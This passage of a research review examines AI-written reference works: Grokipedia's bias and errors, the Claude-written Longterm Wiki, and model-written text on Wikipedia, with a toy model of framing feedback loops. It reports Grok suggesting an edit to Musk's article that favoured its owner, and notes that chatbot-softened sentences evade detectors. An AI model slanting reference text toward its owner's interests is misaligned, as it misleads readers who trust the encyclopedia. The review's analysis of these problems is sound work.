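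The judges used a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy, which might have favored Wikipedia. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same.

Koch and Posztos used a classifier that reads one sentence at a time and estimates the probability that its author supports conservatives, and separately that its author supports liberals. They calculated:

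> lean = average probability of supporting conservatives − average probability of supporting liberals
>
> shift = Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean

One of their examples is a sentence about the governor of Ohio signing an abortion law. Wikipedia reports only that he signed it. Grokipedia begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier's estimate of how likely the author is to support conservatives rises from almost 0 to almost 1.

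In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. For Democrats the figure was 53%, and the average shift was about zero. The researchers then compared the shift in November with a score based on how each politician had voted in Congress, where negative numbers are liberal and positive ones conservative:

> shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

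Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and doesn't favour a party. The formula supports the claim about stretching better than the claim about parties. It does show stretching, but the midpoint is about −0.3, well inside Democratic territory, so a politician with a score of zero moves to the right and only those more liberal than the midpoint move left.

Their result also seems to conflict with that of Vlahos and colleagues, who found Grokipedia less favourable to socially liberal politicians. One would expect its biographies of strong liberals to be flattering if they sound as if liberals wrote them. One sample is international and the other American, which may explain some of the conflict. But the classifier may explain more, because it can't distinguish an author who shares a politician's views from one who describes them at length. It might classify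 a long, hostile account of a senator's liberal positions as liberal.

Findings from Grokipedia's launch week may not apply to the current version. Vlahos and colleagues found that the articles in their sample shrank from an average of about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2. However, the party difference that Koch and Posztos measured was almost identical in February and November, before and after the March rewrite.

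### Critics and defenders

Some of the most telling criticism has come from people who looked themselves up. *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, by DiResta, the researcher who later documented the halt, describes an entry that wrongly accused her team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets. The journalist Bill Adair found two entries about himself, one of which merged his career with a baseball coach's. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), he also complains that the articles are badly written, far too long and often out of date.

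Errors like these can be hard to notice in a fluent article. Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia's but added that her father had died in May 2021, and cited an article from 2017 for this.

Other critics object to the project itself more than to particular mistakes. Gildersleve (2025) considers Grokipedia mostly repackaged Wikipedia without the features that let readers take part. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) treats the halt in updates as a sign of how little anyone depended on the site. Yasseri and Mohammadi argue that Wikipedia's bias is at least visible in its edit histories and public arguments, while Grokipedia's is hidden inside a model.

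The defence has some merit. Adair thinks Grokipedia is good at searching obscure websites for details that Wikipedia lacks, and says it adds balance to some articles, for example with a section on criticisms in his own. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and later a critic of it, found both accurate new material and invented errors in his entry. DiResta and Robertson had reason to be annoyed with the site, but they say many of its articles are thorough and well structured.

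Supporters also have a point about Wikipedia's bias. Vlahos and colleagues cite earlier research that found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia articles to describe right-of-centre public figures more negatively than left-of-centre ones, and their own judges rated Wikipedia as favouring social liberals. This is a reasonable argument for a second encyclopedia, but a weaker one for Grokipedia, which all four judges rated as less neutral than Wikipedia.

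### Its articles on AI safety, effective altruism and the rationalists

None of these studies reports how Grokipedia describes AI safety, effective altruism or the rationalist community. Their results allow some guesses, but these would need checking against the articles.

When Grokipedia launched, xAI had mostly copied Wikipedia's articles on computing, technology and internet culture, and mostly rewritten those on philosophy, society, business and people. If that pattern holds, Grokipedia's articles on AI alignment and LessWrong would be closer to Wikipedia's than its articles on effective altruism, MacAskill and Yudkowsky. But xAI was also more likely to rewrite articles with many disputes or references, and the LessWrong article has many of both. The rewrite of March 2026 could have changed any of these articles.

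Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's articles most resembled Wikipedia's in the introduction, and that the similarity fell steadily further down. Even a rewritten article might therefore open much as Wikipedia's does, and Grokipedia's introduction to effective altruism may have kept Wikipedia's emphasis on FTX.

Similarity scores would be a poor way to detect small but important differences in wording. A sentence calling Bankman-Fried "a major funder of effective altruism" has almost the same embedding as one calling him "a major funder of some organisations in effective altruism", but Wikipedia's editors thought the difference was worth an edit. Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that their method can miss changes this small.

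Looser rules on sources could change Grokipedia's articles more than any political instruction. Wikipedia discourages citing blogs and forums, so its account of the rationalists relies largely on journalists. Counting only the most-cited domains, social networks and other user-generated sites supply 2.8% of Grokipedia's citations, nearly twice Wikipedia's share. Grok might therefore quote LessWrong and the EA Forum freely and produce a more sympathetic article, but it might equally quote hostile posts on X.

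The research on politicians suggests two opposite predictions about Grokipedia's article on effective altruism. Koch and Posztos speculate that Grok writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If it does the same with movements, the article should sound more like an effective altruist than Wikipedia's does. If Grok instead rewrites with a right-wing hostility to the movement, the article should be harsher than Wikipedia's.

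Anyone could test this easily, because Triedman and Mantzarlis published their copy of Grokipedia. A researcher could take the articles on these movements from that copy and from Wikipedia on the same date, remove the encyclopedias' names, and have people mark each sentence of the introductions as praise, criticism or neither. Repeating the test on the current site would show how a year of Grok's edits had changed the introductions. A dozen articles would be too few for statistics but enough to see whether the introduction mentioned the malaria nets.

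### An AI company describing its rivals

xAI competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its model writes the encyclopedia articles about all three. It also writes about the safety researchers who criticise AI companies and the campaigners who want laws to restrict them. An unflattering article on a rival could help xAI win customers, and one that made AI safety look like a fringe cause could weaken support for rules that xAI would have to follow.

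xAI trains Grok, decides which instructions it gets and what it can cite, and runs the software that accepts or rejects complaints. This control could matter even if nobody at the company ordered a slanted article. Anthropic staff who thought an article about their company was unfair would have to appeal to a competitor's product, which they couldn't do from late April to September 2026.

Wikipedia has conflicts of interest too, since alignment researchers wrote much of its article on alignment. But the editor SoerenMind disclosed the connection on a public page where other editors could object, and some did.

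The evidence on how Grokipedia treats the interests of its owner, Elon Musk, is mixed. Reporters at *Time* and NBC News found that its early article on Musk was admiring and left out some of his controversies. On 30 January 2026, the US government released a batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The next day, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned Musk, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

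Koch and Posztos looked for favouritism more systematically. They compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races without its money. The first group's biographies shifted right by 0.172 and the second's by 0.156, a difference that could easily be chance. This is evidence against a simple policy of rewarding Musk's allies, but it is weak evidence about how Grokipedia treats his business rivals.

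If Grokipedia is biased on AI safety, the direction isn't obvious. Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. But he has also built a company that trains them. Grokipedia's articles could describe the danger as serious and still be unfair to the people and laboratories working on it.

To measure the conflict directly, a researcher could score the articles on xAI and its rivals for praise, using Wikipedia as a baseline:

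> owner's advantage = (Grokipedia − Wikipedia, for xAI) − (Grokipedia − Wikipedia, averaged over rival companies)

Subtracting Wikipedia's scores accounts for some companies having earned more criticism than others, but it wouldn't correct for any bias in Wikipedia that applied to only one of the companies.

### How often chatbots cite it

In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's newest models, often cited Grokipedia. *The Verge* also found citations of Grokipedia in Google's AI products, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, mostly in answers to obscure or very specific factual questions. An OpenAI spokesperson defended ChatGPT, telling *The Verge* that it shows its sources so users can judge them. Google declined to comment. Yasseri, quoted by Trinity College Dublin, warned that people easily mistake fluency for reliability.

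The best available count comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells data to marketers who want their websites to rank well. Its March 2026 analysis, which DiResta and Robertson cite, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million, or about 70 times as many.

The size of the two encyclopedias doesn't explain the gap. Grokipedia already had over five million articles by then, against Wikipedia's roughly seven million, so Wikipedia received about 3.5 citations per article and Grokipedia fewer than 0.1. But the totals depend on which questions Ahrefs put to the chatbots, and marketers care more about products than moral philosophy. The ratio could be quite different for questions about effective altruism.

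Search rankings probably have a large effect on how often chatbots cite Grokipedia, because a chatbot can only cite pages that its search tool finds. Grokipedia's visibility in Google rose quickly over the winter, then fell sharply in February 2026, including in Google's AI answers. The number of citations in one month may therefore be a poor predictor of the number in the next.

Readership figures are even harder to interpret. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits to the whole site in June 2026. According to DiResta and Robertson, Grokipedia's own counter showed more than 83 million views of the article on Barack Obama since launch, and 16 million of the one on Musk. People are unlikely to have opened one article that often on a site with so few visits. Automated programs may account for much of the difference, and some could be collecting text for search engines or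 model training.

Grokipedia, like Wikipedia, probably matters most for subjects that few others have written about. A chatbot asked who funds a small AI safety organisation might find little besides Grokipedia's article and repeat whatever Grok wrote there.

Grokipedia's effect on pretraining is unknown. In a conversation published by Lawfare, DiResta asked whether this sort of material was entering training data, and left the question open. The corpora used to train Olmo 3 and the first Comma model are too old to contain any Grokipedia articles. Corpora limited to openly licensed text could include the articles that carry Wikipedia's licence but should exclude most of the rewritten ones, which xAI released on more restrictive terms. Ordinary web crawls do not filter pages by licence.

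If newer models learn from Grokipedia, Wikipedia's influence will be harder to trace. The definition of effective altruism as "impartially calculating benefits" was on Wikipedia by July 2025, three months before xAI made its copy. A model that repeats the phrase may have learned it from Grokipedia, even if its developer excluded all of Wikipedia from its training data.

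## Longterm Wiki, an AI-assisted encyclopedia from the AI safety community

Longterm Wiki is an encyclopedia of roughly 600 pages, mostly about AI risk. Like Grokipedia, it is written largely by a language model, but openly from the viewpoint of people who already worry about AI. Nobody seems to have published evidence that models train on it or that chatbots cite it. Still, it shows how easily one person can now produce a reference work with a chosen framing.

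### One person and Claude

Ozzie Gooen made the wiki with scripts and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He also founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small non-profit that built estimation software for researchers. However, he treated the wiki as something between an official product and a personal project.

A basic page cost about $3 to $6 to add, and a better one $10 to $30. At those prices, 600 basic pages would cost $1,800 to $3,600.

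Gooen wanted the pages to reflect roughly what a typical longtermist thinks, especially about AI. Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. Gooen warned readers that Claude supplied many of the percentages and letter grades, and that any without a citation could be guesses.

The wiki's description of itself gives people a larger role than Gooen's account does. Its article *Grokipedia* includes a table comparing Longterm Wiki with other reference works, which lists the wiki's content as coming from an "AI-assisted pipeline, human editorial". Both accounts could be true if Gooen chose the topics and set the rules while Claude did the writing. But a reader of the table might well assume that an editor reviewed each page, and Gooen's account gives no reason to think that happened.

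It's unclear whether anyone still maintains the wiki. In June 2026 Gooen announced a move to Google DeepMind to work on AI safety, which left QURI with no full-time staff. The announcement, *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, lists three projects that QURI will keep running and two that it will close, and the wiki isn't among them. The wiki's automatic fact checks include results dated 18 May 2026, so it was active until shortly before Gooen left.

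If Gooen still runs the wiki, a Google employee is in charge of pages about Google's competitors, including one on Anthropic's investors and one on the OpenAI Foundation. This conflict of interest is much milder than xAI's, since Gooen built the wiki before taking the job.

### A declared viewpoint

The *Start Here* page in an early version of the wiki says that the wiki came from the AI safety community, reflects that community's perspective and "does not claim neutrality". It presents the wiki as a map of existential risk from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, and of the arguments, organisations and possible responses.

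Gooen meant Longterm Wiki to represent one side, so a complaint that it is one-sided would be much weaker than the same complaint about Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to represent the significant published views on a subject in proportion to their prominence. They don't always manage it, and alignment researchers wrote much of the article on AI alignment, but someone who thinks that article is one-sided can appeal to the rule and change the text.

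The declaration is more honest than a false claim of neutrality, and it lets readers allow for the bias, though it's harder to judge how much to allow. *Start Here* promises the strongest arguments on each side of the main debates, but describes the wiki's scope as the range of views "within AI safety". It invites sceptics to use the wiki to understand what researchers believe. According to Longterm Wiki's *About This Wiki*, the wiki's database of experts covers AI safety researchers and their positions on disputed questions, so a computer scientist who thinks the whole subject is a distraction wouldn't obviously belong in it.

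One of the headline figures shows how this can skew a summary. The introductory page gives a range of 5% to 90% for estimates of "P(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Although that range is wide, the median AI researcher answered 5% in the 2023 survey whose question Kauk later put to chatbots, so about half of them were at or below the bottof the wiki's range. The wordings may differ, since the wiki's page doesn't define the term, but a model that learned this range would probably understate how many researchers think the risk is small.

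The wiki's purpose also affects its framing. Longterm Wiki describes itself as a tool to help funders, researchers and policymakers decide where the next dollar or hour of research should go. Its main categories are risks, responses to them, and the "parameters" that both affect, such as public trust and how intensely AI developers are racing. A reader who disagrees with every estimate on the site can still come away thinking of AI mainly as a set of dangers and countermeasures. Wikipedia's introduction to alignment has some of the same effect, though at least partly because of the article's subject.

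### How it describes another AI-written encyclopedia

The page on Grokipedia is a good example of the wiki's style. It begins with a summary of the site's growth, political bias, scientific errors and copying, and then a table that rates its quality "Low" and its reliability "Poor". The criticism comes mostly from newspapers and magazines. The page has no section on Grokipedia's merits, although some of the site's critics have praised its detail and structure.

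The page's facts are broadly right but out of date. Its figures stop in January 2026, when Grokipedia's traffic from Google was rising fast, so the page omits the sharp fall in February and the halt in editing that began in April. Its statement that "some" Grokipedia articles are copies or adaptations of Wikipedia's is an understatement, because more than half carried Wikipedia's licence at launch.

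The page criticises xAI for having Grok review its own writing, because a model checking itself is not an independent check. It concludes that AI safety projects should keep people in charge of editing. That advice is sensible, but the criticism also applies to Longterm Wiki, where Claude wrote the pages and assigned many of the grades.

The page also warns about model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose rare and specialised knowledge. It says Grokipedia's six million articles contribute to the problem. Longterm Wiki's pages are also AI-written and on the open web, though there is only about one for every ten thousand Grokipedia articles.

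### What its ratings and checks measure

Longterm Wiki rates each substantive page from 0 to 10 on six qualities: focus, novelty, rigour, completeness, concreteness and actionability (whether it could change a reader's decisions). Software combines the ratings into a score out of 100. The page on deceptive alignment, the idea that an AI might behave well in training while pursuing other goals, scores 75.

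Rigour covers the quality and precision of the evidence, so a badly sourced page should lose points. Balance is not one of the six qualities, so a page could score very well while leaving out the best argument against its conclusion. A plain description of a disagreement might lose points for not helping a funder choose.

One of the site's automatic tests enforces a rule against setting scores by hand. The rule stops an author from inflating a favourite page's score, but it also stops an expert from lowering a bad page's score. Most of the other tests listed in the technical guide check for broken links, badly formed diagrams or stray dollar signs, rather than whether the site's claims are true.

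Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* covers 10,239 records that software compared with outside sources. The software confirmed 7,562, found issues with 1,363 and couldn't verify 1,314, including 265 with dead links. The headline accuracy rate of 98% depends on a generous choice of denominator, because the confirmed records are only 74% of the total.

| Records counted | Calculation | Share confirmed |
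|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, contradicted or outdated (the headline rate) | 7,562 ÷ (7,562 + 141 + 28) | 98% |
| Confirmed or with any issue | 7,562 ÷ (7,562 + 1,363) | 85% |
| All records checked | 7,562 ÷ 10,239 | 74% |

The headline rate leaves out the records that the software couldn't verify, and it seems to leave out nearly 1,200 others that had some other issue. Some of those issues may be trivial, so the actual accuracy is probably above 85%, but it is below 98%.

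Even a perfect score would be little evidence of fair framing, because the records include items such as an organisation's revenue or annual expenses. A page could get a charity's budget right and still give a misleading account of its work. The checks are still better than having Claude reread its own pages, because they use independent outside sources, even if thechosen checker is not independent.

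A dispute over one number shows what such checks can miss. The Giving Pledge is a promise by very rich people to donate at least half their wealth. A reader of the wiki wrote that only 36% of the original signatories who had died kept their pledge, and argued from this that the pledges of Anthropic's founders should be legally binding. The reader attributed the figure to Gooen, who replied that Claude Code had put the wiki together and recommended some paranoia about specifics.

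The figure seems to come from a report by the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, on 22 American signatories who had died. Only 14 of them were original signatories, so either the wiki or the reader described the group wrongly. According to the report, eight of the 22 (36%) had given away at least half their wealth, and the "remaining" 13 had given less. That leaves out one person, apparently Chuck Feeney, who gave away his entire $8 billion fortune. Counting him raises the share to nine in 22, or 41%.

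A program that checked the wiki against its source would probably have confirmed the 36%, because the source itself appears to have miscounted. The difference hardly affects the argument about Anthropic. The reader in this exchange had taken Claude's page for Gooen's own writing, which shows how AI-written text can gain a human author's authority. Gooen then had Claude brainstorm ways to enforce such pledges, and the results became another wiki page.

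Another reader knew that Claude had generated the wiki's estimate of the donations and disputed it, but the estimate still made them more optimistic about how much money would go to good causes.

### AISafety.info

AISafety.info is another reference work from the same community, written by people. Longterm Wiki's *AI-Assisted Knowledge Management* describes it as a volunteer-maintained site with more than 280 answers to questions about existential risk from AI. Volunteers and fellowship participants edit the answers, and the site's quality control combines human review with a voting system.

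With human authors, readers can hold someone responsible for a mistake. But human authorship doesn't make the site neutral, because volunteers who explain AI risk presumably think the risk is serious. The two sites probably differ more in how errors arise than in which side they take.

AISafety.info also has a chatbot, Stampy, which searches a collection of documents that people in the field have written about alignment and bases its answers on them. That is a reasonable way to build a specialist tool, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini uses the site.

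Longterm Wiki's page on AISafety.info scores 45 out of 100, and its page on itself scores 63. These are ratings of the pages, not of the projects. But the 45 appears beside AISafety.info's name and a summary of its work, so a person or a model could easily mistake it for a rating of the project.

### Whether models use either site

Some training corpora are too old to include Longterm Wiki. Olmo 3's web pages, for instance, run only to the end of 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code. AISafety.info is older, so they could include pages from it. Developers of newer commercial models publish too little about their training data for anyone to tell whether it includes either site.

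Longterm Wiki is large enough to matter if a developer includes it in training data. If its pages average 2,000 words, which is a guess, 600 of them would contain 1.2 million words, or about 1.5 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues began to see false beliefs in models at around that amount, but all of their text supported one claim, while the wiki's covers hundreds of subjects.

As with Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the effect would probably be greatest for subjects that few other sources cover. Gooen offered to add pages on request, so a little-known AI safety group could have got a detailed page for a few dollars.

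The wiki declares its viewpoint in a disclaimer on its introductory page, and the technical guide doesn't repeat it. A person can read the disclaimer once and remember it while browsing, but a model might be trained on a page about a risk without it, and a chatbot might retrieve that page without it. In a training corpus, the introductory page and the page about the risk may be separate documents with thousands of others between them, and a quality filter might drop one and keep the other.

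Gooen expected people to read the wiki through language models, and suggested having one summarise the relevant parts. The summary could then present another model's guess as a finding, without the warning about uncited numbers.

The site also repeats some of its framing in the previews attached to links between pages. Each preview has a short summary and a quality score, and the one for AISafety.info has the same wording on at least two pages. A crawler that kept the previews would collect a page's summary again from every page that linked to it. Removing duplicate pages wouldn't remove these repeated summaries, because the pages they appear on are different.

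Those previews would make it fairly easy to detect whether a model had learned Longterm Wiki's text. A researcher could switch off the model's search tool, give the model the first half of several previews, and see whether it completed them with the wiki's wording and scores. With search switched on, the researcher could ask chatbots about 50 small AI safety organisations and count how often the answers linked to Longterm Wiki, AISafety.info, Wikipedia or the organisation's own website.

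## Language models as drafters of Wikipedia articles

Language models have written some of Wikipedia, but how much is uncertain. Detectors flagged about 5% of new English articles as model-written in August 2024, and nobody seems to have published a site-wide figure since. In March 2026 English Wikipedia banned model-written article text, apart from translations and minor corrections. Any banned text that editors miss could introduce a model's framing, which later models may learn.

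### How much models have written

Programs were writing Wikipedia articles long before ChatGPT. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), Wikipedia's first bot wrote articles from US census results, and automatically generated articles still make up over half of the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. A language model describing a social movement has to make framing choices, such as what to mention first, that hardly arise when a bot puts a town's population into a template.

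Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two detectors on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set each detector to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when few people used models to write. GPTZero, a commercial detector, flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.4%, which falls to 4.4% after subtracting the expected false alarms. Binoculars, an open-source detector, flagged 96.

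Both detectors flagged the same 45 articles, about nine times as many as expected if their results were unrelated. They never falsely flagged the same older article. Language models therefore probably wrote most of the 45.

The researchers read the edit histories of those 45 articles. Eight promoted organisations such as small businesses, and another eight pushed a viewpoint, often on a divisive political topic. One user changed the outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", then an hour later created a model-written article about a related uprising. Wikipedia's editors removed the user's flagged pages and banned them for running several accounts.

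Models had affected existing articles less than new ones. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the frequency of words that models favour, such as "crucial", with the trend before ChatGPT. They estimated that the models' influence had reached about 1% in some subject categories by January 2025, though the estimate changed with the choice of words.

The newest figures come from Wiki Education, which teaches students and others to edit and brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, reports that Pangram, another commercial detector, flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles (5.8%) written through its programmes since 2022.

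The share of students' work that Pangram flagged as AI-written peaked in spring 2025. Wiki Education then began emailing participants whenever their text was flagged, and by mid-2026 the share had fallen to just above 10%, according to its report *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Most of the flagged text was in practice pages, not live articles. The warnings probably helped, but there was no comparison group, and the share would also have fallen if students had learned to disguise chatbot writing.

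AI-generated text has spread faster on the rest of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026, 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most-linked ones, a group that includes Wikimedia's sites, WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The paper gives no separate figure for Wikipedia.

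### How far to trust the detectors

Detectors of machine-written text are less accurate when the model's writing task is more realistic. In *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), four ready-made detectors, including Binoculars, were right more than 93% of the time on articles that a model had written from a bare instruction and a title. On more realistic tasks, such as continuing a paragraph or summarising an article, their accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

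Detectors did worst on the task closest to framing, in which models rewrote biased sentences to make them neutral, as Wikipedia's editors often do. Even with its threshold tuned for the task, Binoculars was right only 52% of the time on single English sentences. Detectors the researchers trained on this kind of text reached 64%. Someone who used a chatbot to soften one sentence about FTX would therefore run little risk of detection.

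Quaremba and colleagues didn't test Pangram or GPTZero. Pangram seems to produce few false alarms on Wikipedia prose, since it classed all the student edits made between 2015 and ChatGPT's launch as human. But Wiki Education says it has no good way to tell how much model-written text Pangram misses. Visokay and colleagues correct their estimates for both false alarms and missed text, while Brooks and colleagues correct only for false alarms and describe their figure as a lower bound.

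### What the rules allow

English Wikipedia tightened its rules in several steps.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Editors can nominate some unreviewed model-written pages for rapid deletion |
| 24 November 2025 | A guideline tells editors not to generate new articles from scratch |
| 20 March 2026 | A new guideline bans generating or rewriting text in any article |
| By 27 March 2026 | The exception for an editor's own writing shrinks from "refinements" to "basic copyedits" |

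The November guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, left editors free to have a model expand or rewrite an existing article. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors had regarded the guideline as a placeholder. Editors approved its replacement by 40 votes to 2, according to Quartz.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models bans the practice because model-written text often violates the site's core content policies. It allows two exceptions. Editors may have a model suggest changes to their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate rules. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), published a week later, quotes the narrower wording on copyediting.

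A June 2026 copy of Wikipedia's information page on large language models explains how editors should apply the ban. Basic copyediting means fixing spelling or splitting an overlong sentence, and anything requiring real rephrasing counts as rewriting. The ban also covers drafts. If editors are reasonably certain that a model wrote a passage, they can act on it without listing its faults, and whoever wants to keep it has to show that it meets the rules.

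The same page lets editors ask a model for an outline, a critique or ideas for new material, as long as they check its suggestions. The ban therefore largely doesn't cover a model's influence on framing. An editor could ask a chatbot what an introduction to effective altruism should cover, receive a list that omits FTX, and write the introduction from it by hand. The list would determine which facts appeared, but detectors of AI-written text couldn't catch this because the editor wrote every word.

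Editors could also bring model-written articles into English Wikipedia by translating them from editions with looser rules. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, notes that policies on AI have developed unevenly across languages. Brooks and colleagues had already warned that translation could spread model-written articles.

Translators have also used chatbots without checking the output. Data Phoenix describes OKA, an organisation that paid editors in poorer countries a stipend of a little under $400 and encouraged them to translate articles with chatbots such as Grok and ChatGPT. Wikipedia's editors found translations that nobody seemed to have reviewed, and OKA's editors had to meet stricter standards afterwards.

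### Whether editors comply

Nobody seems to have measured how well editors have obeyed the March ban. 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* that complaints about model-written text had overwhelmed some editors before the ban. In November 2025, Gildersleve expected some users to keep using models, in both good and bad faith, although most committed editors opposed their use.

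Wiki Education's results can't show whether the ban works, because it had already been telling its participants since mid-2025 not to paste in chatbot text. But the results do show what close supervision can achieve. In autumn 2025, only 5% of participants received an alert about a live article, when the earlier trend had suggested about 25%. Staff checked participants' work almost as they typed, which is more supervision than ordinary editors get.

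Enforcing the guideline depends on knowing whether a model wrote a passage. The guideline warns that some people naturally write like a chatbot, so style alone doesn't justify a penalty. The information page says editors often can't be certain, though many people admit to using a model when asked. Editors also disagree about what to remove. Wiki Education proposed deleting several articles as fabricated, but other editors withdrew the proposals.

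Tags would make the model-written share easier to count. *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement* (Bayer, 2026) reviews a plan for editors to tag each edit with how they used AI. The tags would record honest use, but editors who are breaking the ban have a reason to leave them off.

### How a framing could return to the models

Suppose that an editor used a model to rewrite the introduction to Wikipedia's article on effective altruism.

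1. The model has learned about the movement from forums, newspapers and Wikipedia. GPT-5-mini, for example, wrote an article from memory that gave something close to Wikipedia's old definition and left out FTX's collapse.
2. The editor asks for a neutral introduction and pastes in the result.
3. Other editors leave it there because it reads well and contains no obvious errors.
4. Other websites copy the article, and a developer includes a new copy of Wikipedia in a training corpus.
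5. The next model meets the same framing in an encyclopedia as well as on the forums, and is a little more likely to repeat it.

The third step is plausible because readers tend to like how models write. *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias* (Bayer and Bri, 2026) reviews an experiment in which participants judged models' neutrality edits more neutral and more fluent than human ones. But according to Wikipedia's information page, models' text may be neutral in tone without being neutral in substance.

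Such a rewrite could undo a deliberate decision by editors even if it contained no false statements. For example, a model would probably change "impartially calculating benefits" back to the movement's familiar definition of itself.

The whole cycle would usually take years. Retrieval can shorten it, because another editor might ask a chatbot about the movement the same day, get an answer based on the rewritten introduction, and paste it into a related article.

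### How an unsupported claim gets a source

False claims can gain authority through circular citation, in which a source that seems to confirm a claim on Wikipedia actually got it from Wikipedia. This has happened without AI, but chatbots produce many claims that could gain authority this way. When Wiki Education's staff checked the 178 flagged articles, only 7% had invented sources. More than two-thirds failed verification because they cited real and relevant sources that didn't contain the claims.

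A model might draft an article on a small AI safety charity and write that most of its money came from Bankman-Fried, citing a real newspaper report that mentions only a single grant. A journalist in a hurry could then repeat the claim in a profile of the charity. Suppose an editor later notices that the original citation doesn't support the sentence, looks for a better one, and cites the profile. The claim would then pass the check it failed before, even though the editor followed the rules.

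Journalists whose work Wikipedia cites may also use chatbots. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly at small local papers. Wikipedia tells editors not to cite model-written works unless a reliable publisher has checked them, but editors can rarely tell how a reporter worked.

Wikipedia's edit history records when a sentence first appeared, so an editor can check whether the profile was published before or after it. A language model trained on both pages is unlikely to make that comparison. The claim would appear twice in its training data, and Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can make models favor a source they would otherwise give less weight.

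### A toy model of the loop

A small calculation shows where such a loop could lead. It's only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. Take the framing to be mentioning FTX in the introduction to an article about effective altruism or one of its organisations. Four quantities matter:

- *h* is the share of human-written introductions that mention FTX, here 0.6.
- *b* is the share in the model's other sources, such as forums, here 0.2.
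- *w* is the weight the model gives to the encyclopedia, here 0.5.
- *a* is the share of the encyclopedia's text that the model drafts.

In each round, developers train a model on the current encyclopedia and the other sources, then people and the model write the next encyclopedia:

> model's share = w × encyclopedia's share + (1 − w) × b
>
> encyclopedia's next share = (1 − a) × h + a × model's share

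Repeating these two steps brings the encyclopedia to a fixed level:

> settling point = ((1 − a)h + a(1 − w)b) ÷ (1 − aw)

| Round | Model drafts 10% (a = 0.1) | Model drafts 80% (a = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Settling point | 0.58 | 0.33 |

The loop converges because each round shrinks the remaining distance to the settling point to *aw* times its previous size (5% in the first case and 40% in the second). The settling point always lies between *h* and *b*. The encyclopedia moves towards the forums' framing, and it moves further when the model drafts more of it. If the model drafted 5%, roughly the flagged share of new articles in 2024, the encyclopedia would settle at 0.59.

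A model that relies more on the encyclopedia changes it less. With *a* at 0.8, raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the settling point from 0.33 to 0.49, because the model mostly reproduces what editors had already written and brings in less outside framing from the rest of its training data.

The loop can amplify a framing if the model exaggerates whatever is most common. Suppose the model mentions FTX only when more than half of its weighted sources do. At the start that share is 0.4, so the model never mentions FTX. If it drafts 80% of the text, the encyclopedia's share drops to 0.12, below that of both the human editors and the forums. If it drafts 10%, the same rule lowers the encyclopedia's share only to 0.54.

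Real models may, to some extent, drop unusual views and repeat typical ones. Chatbots' estimates of the risk from AI varied far less than researchers' estimates, which is consistent with this tendency.

The calculation also assumes that people's writing stays independent of the encyclopedia. If human editors started to imitate the drafts around them, *h* would move with the encyclopedia, and the framing would drift all the way to *b*. If the forums copied the encyclopedia instead, the framing would drift back towards *h*. If both happened, neither group's writing would keep the framing stable, and small chance changes could accumulate.

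### Models trained on models' output

The best-known research on this kind of loop is about model collapse, in which models get worse when they are trained on other models' text. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* (2025) quotes Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation, who argues that this risk makes Wikipedia more valuable because developers will need a steady supply of human writing. John Cummings of Wikimedia Sweden compared the process to inbreeding and called it the Habsburg AI effect.

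In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. The models first lost information about rare material, and later ones produced repetitive nonsense. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building led to a list of jackrabbits. Keeping a tenth of the original text in every round made the decline much smaller.

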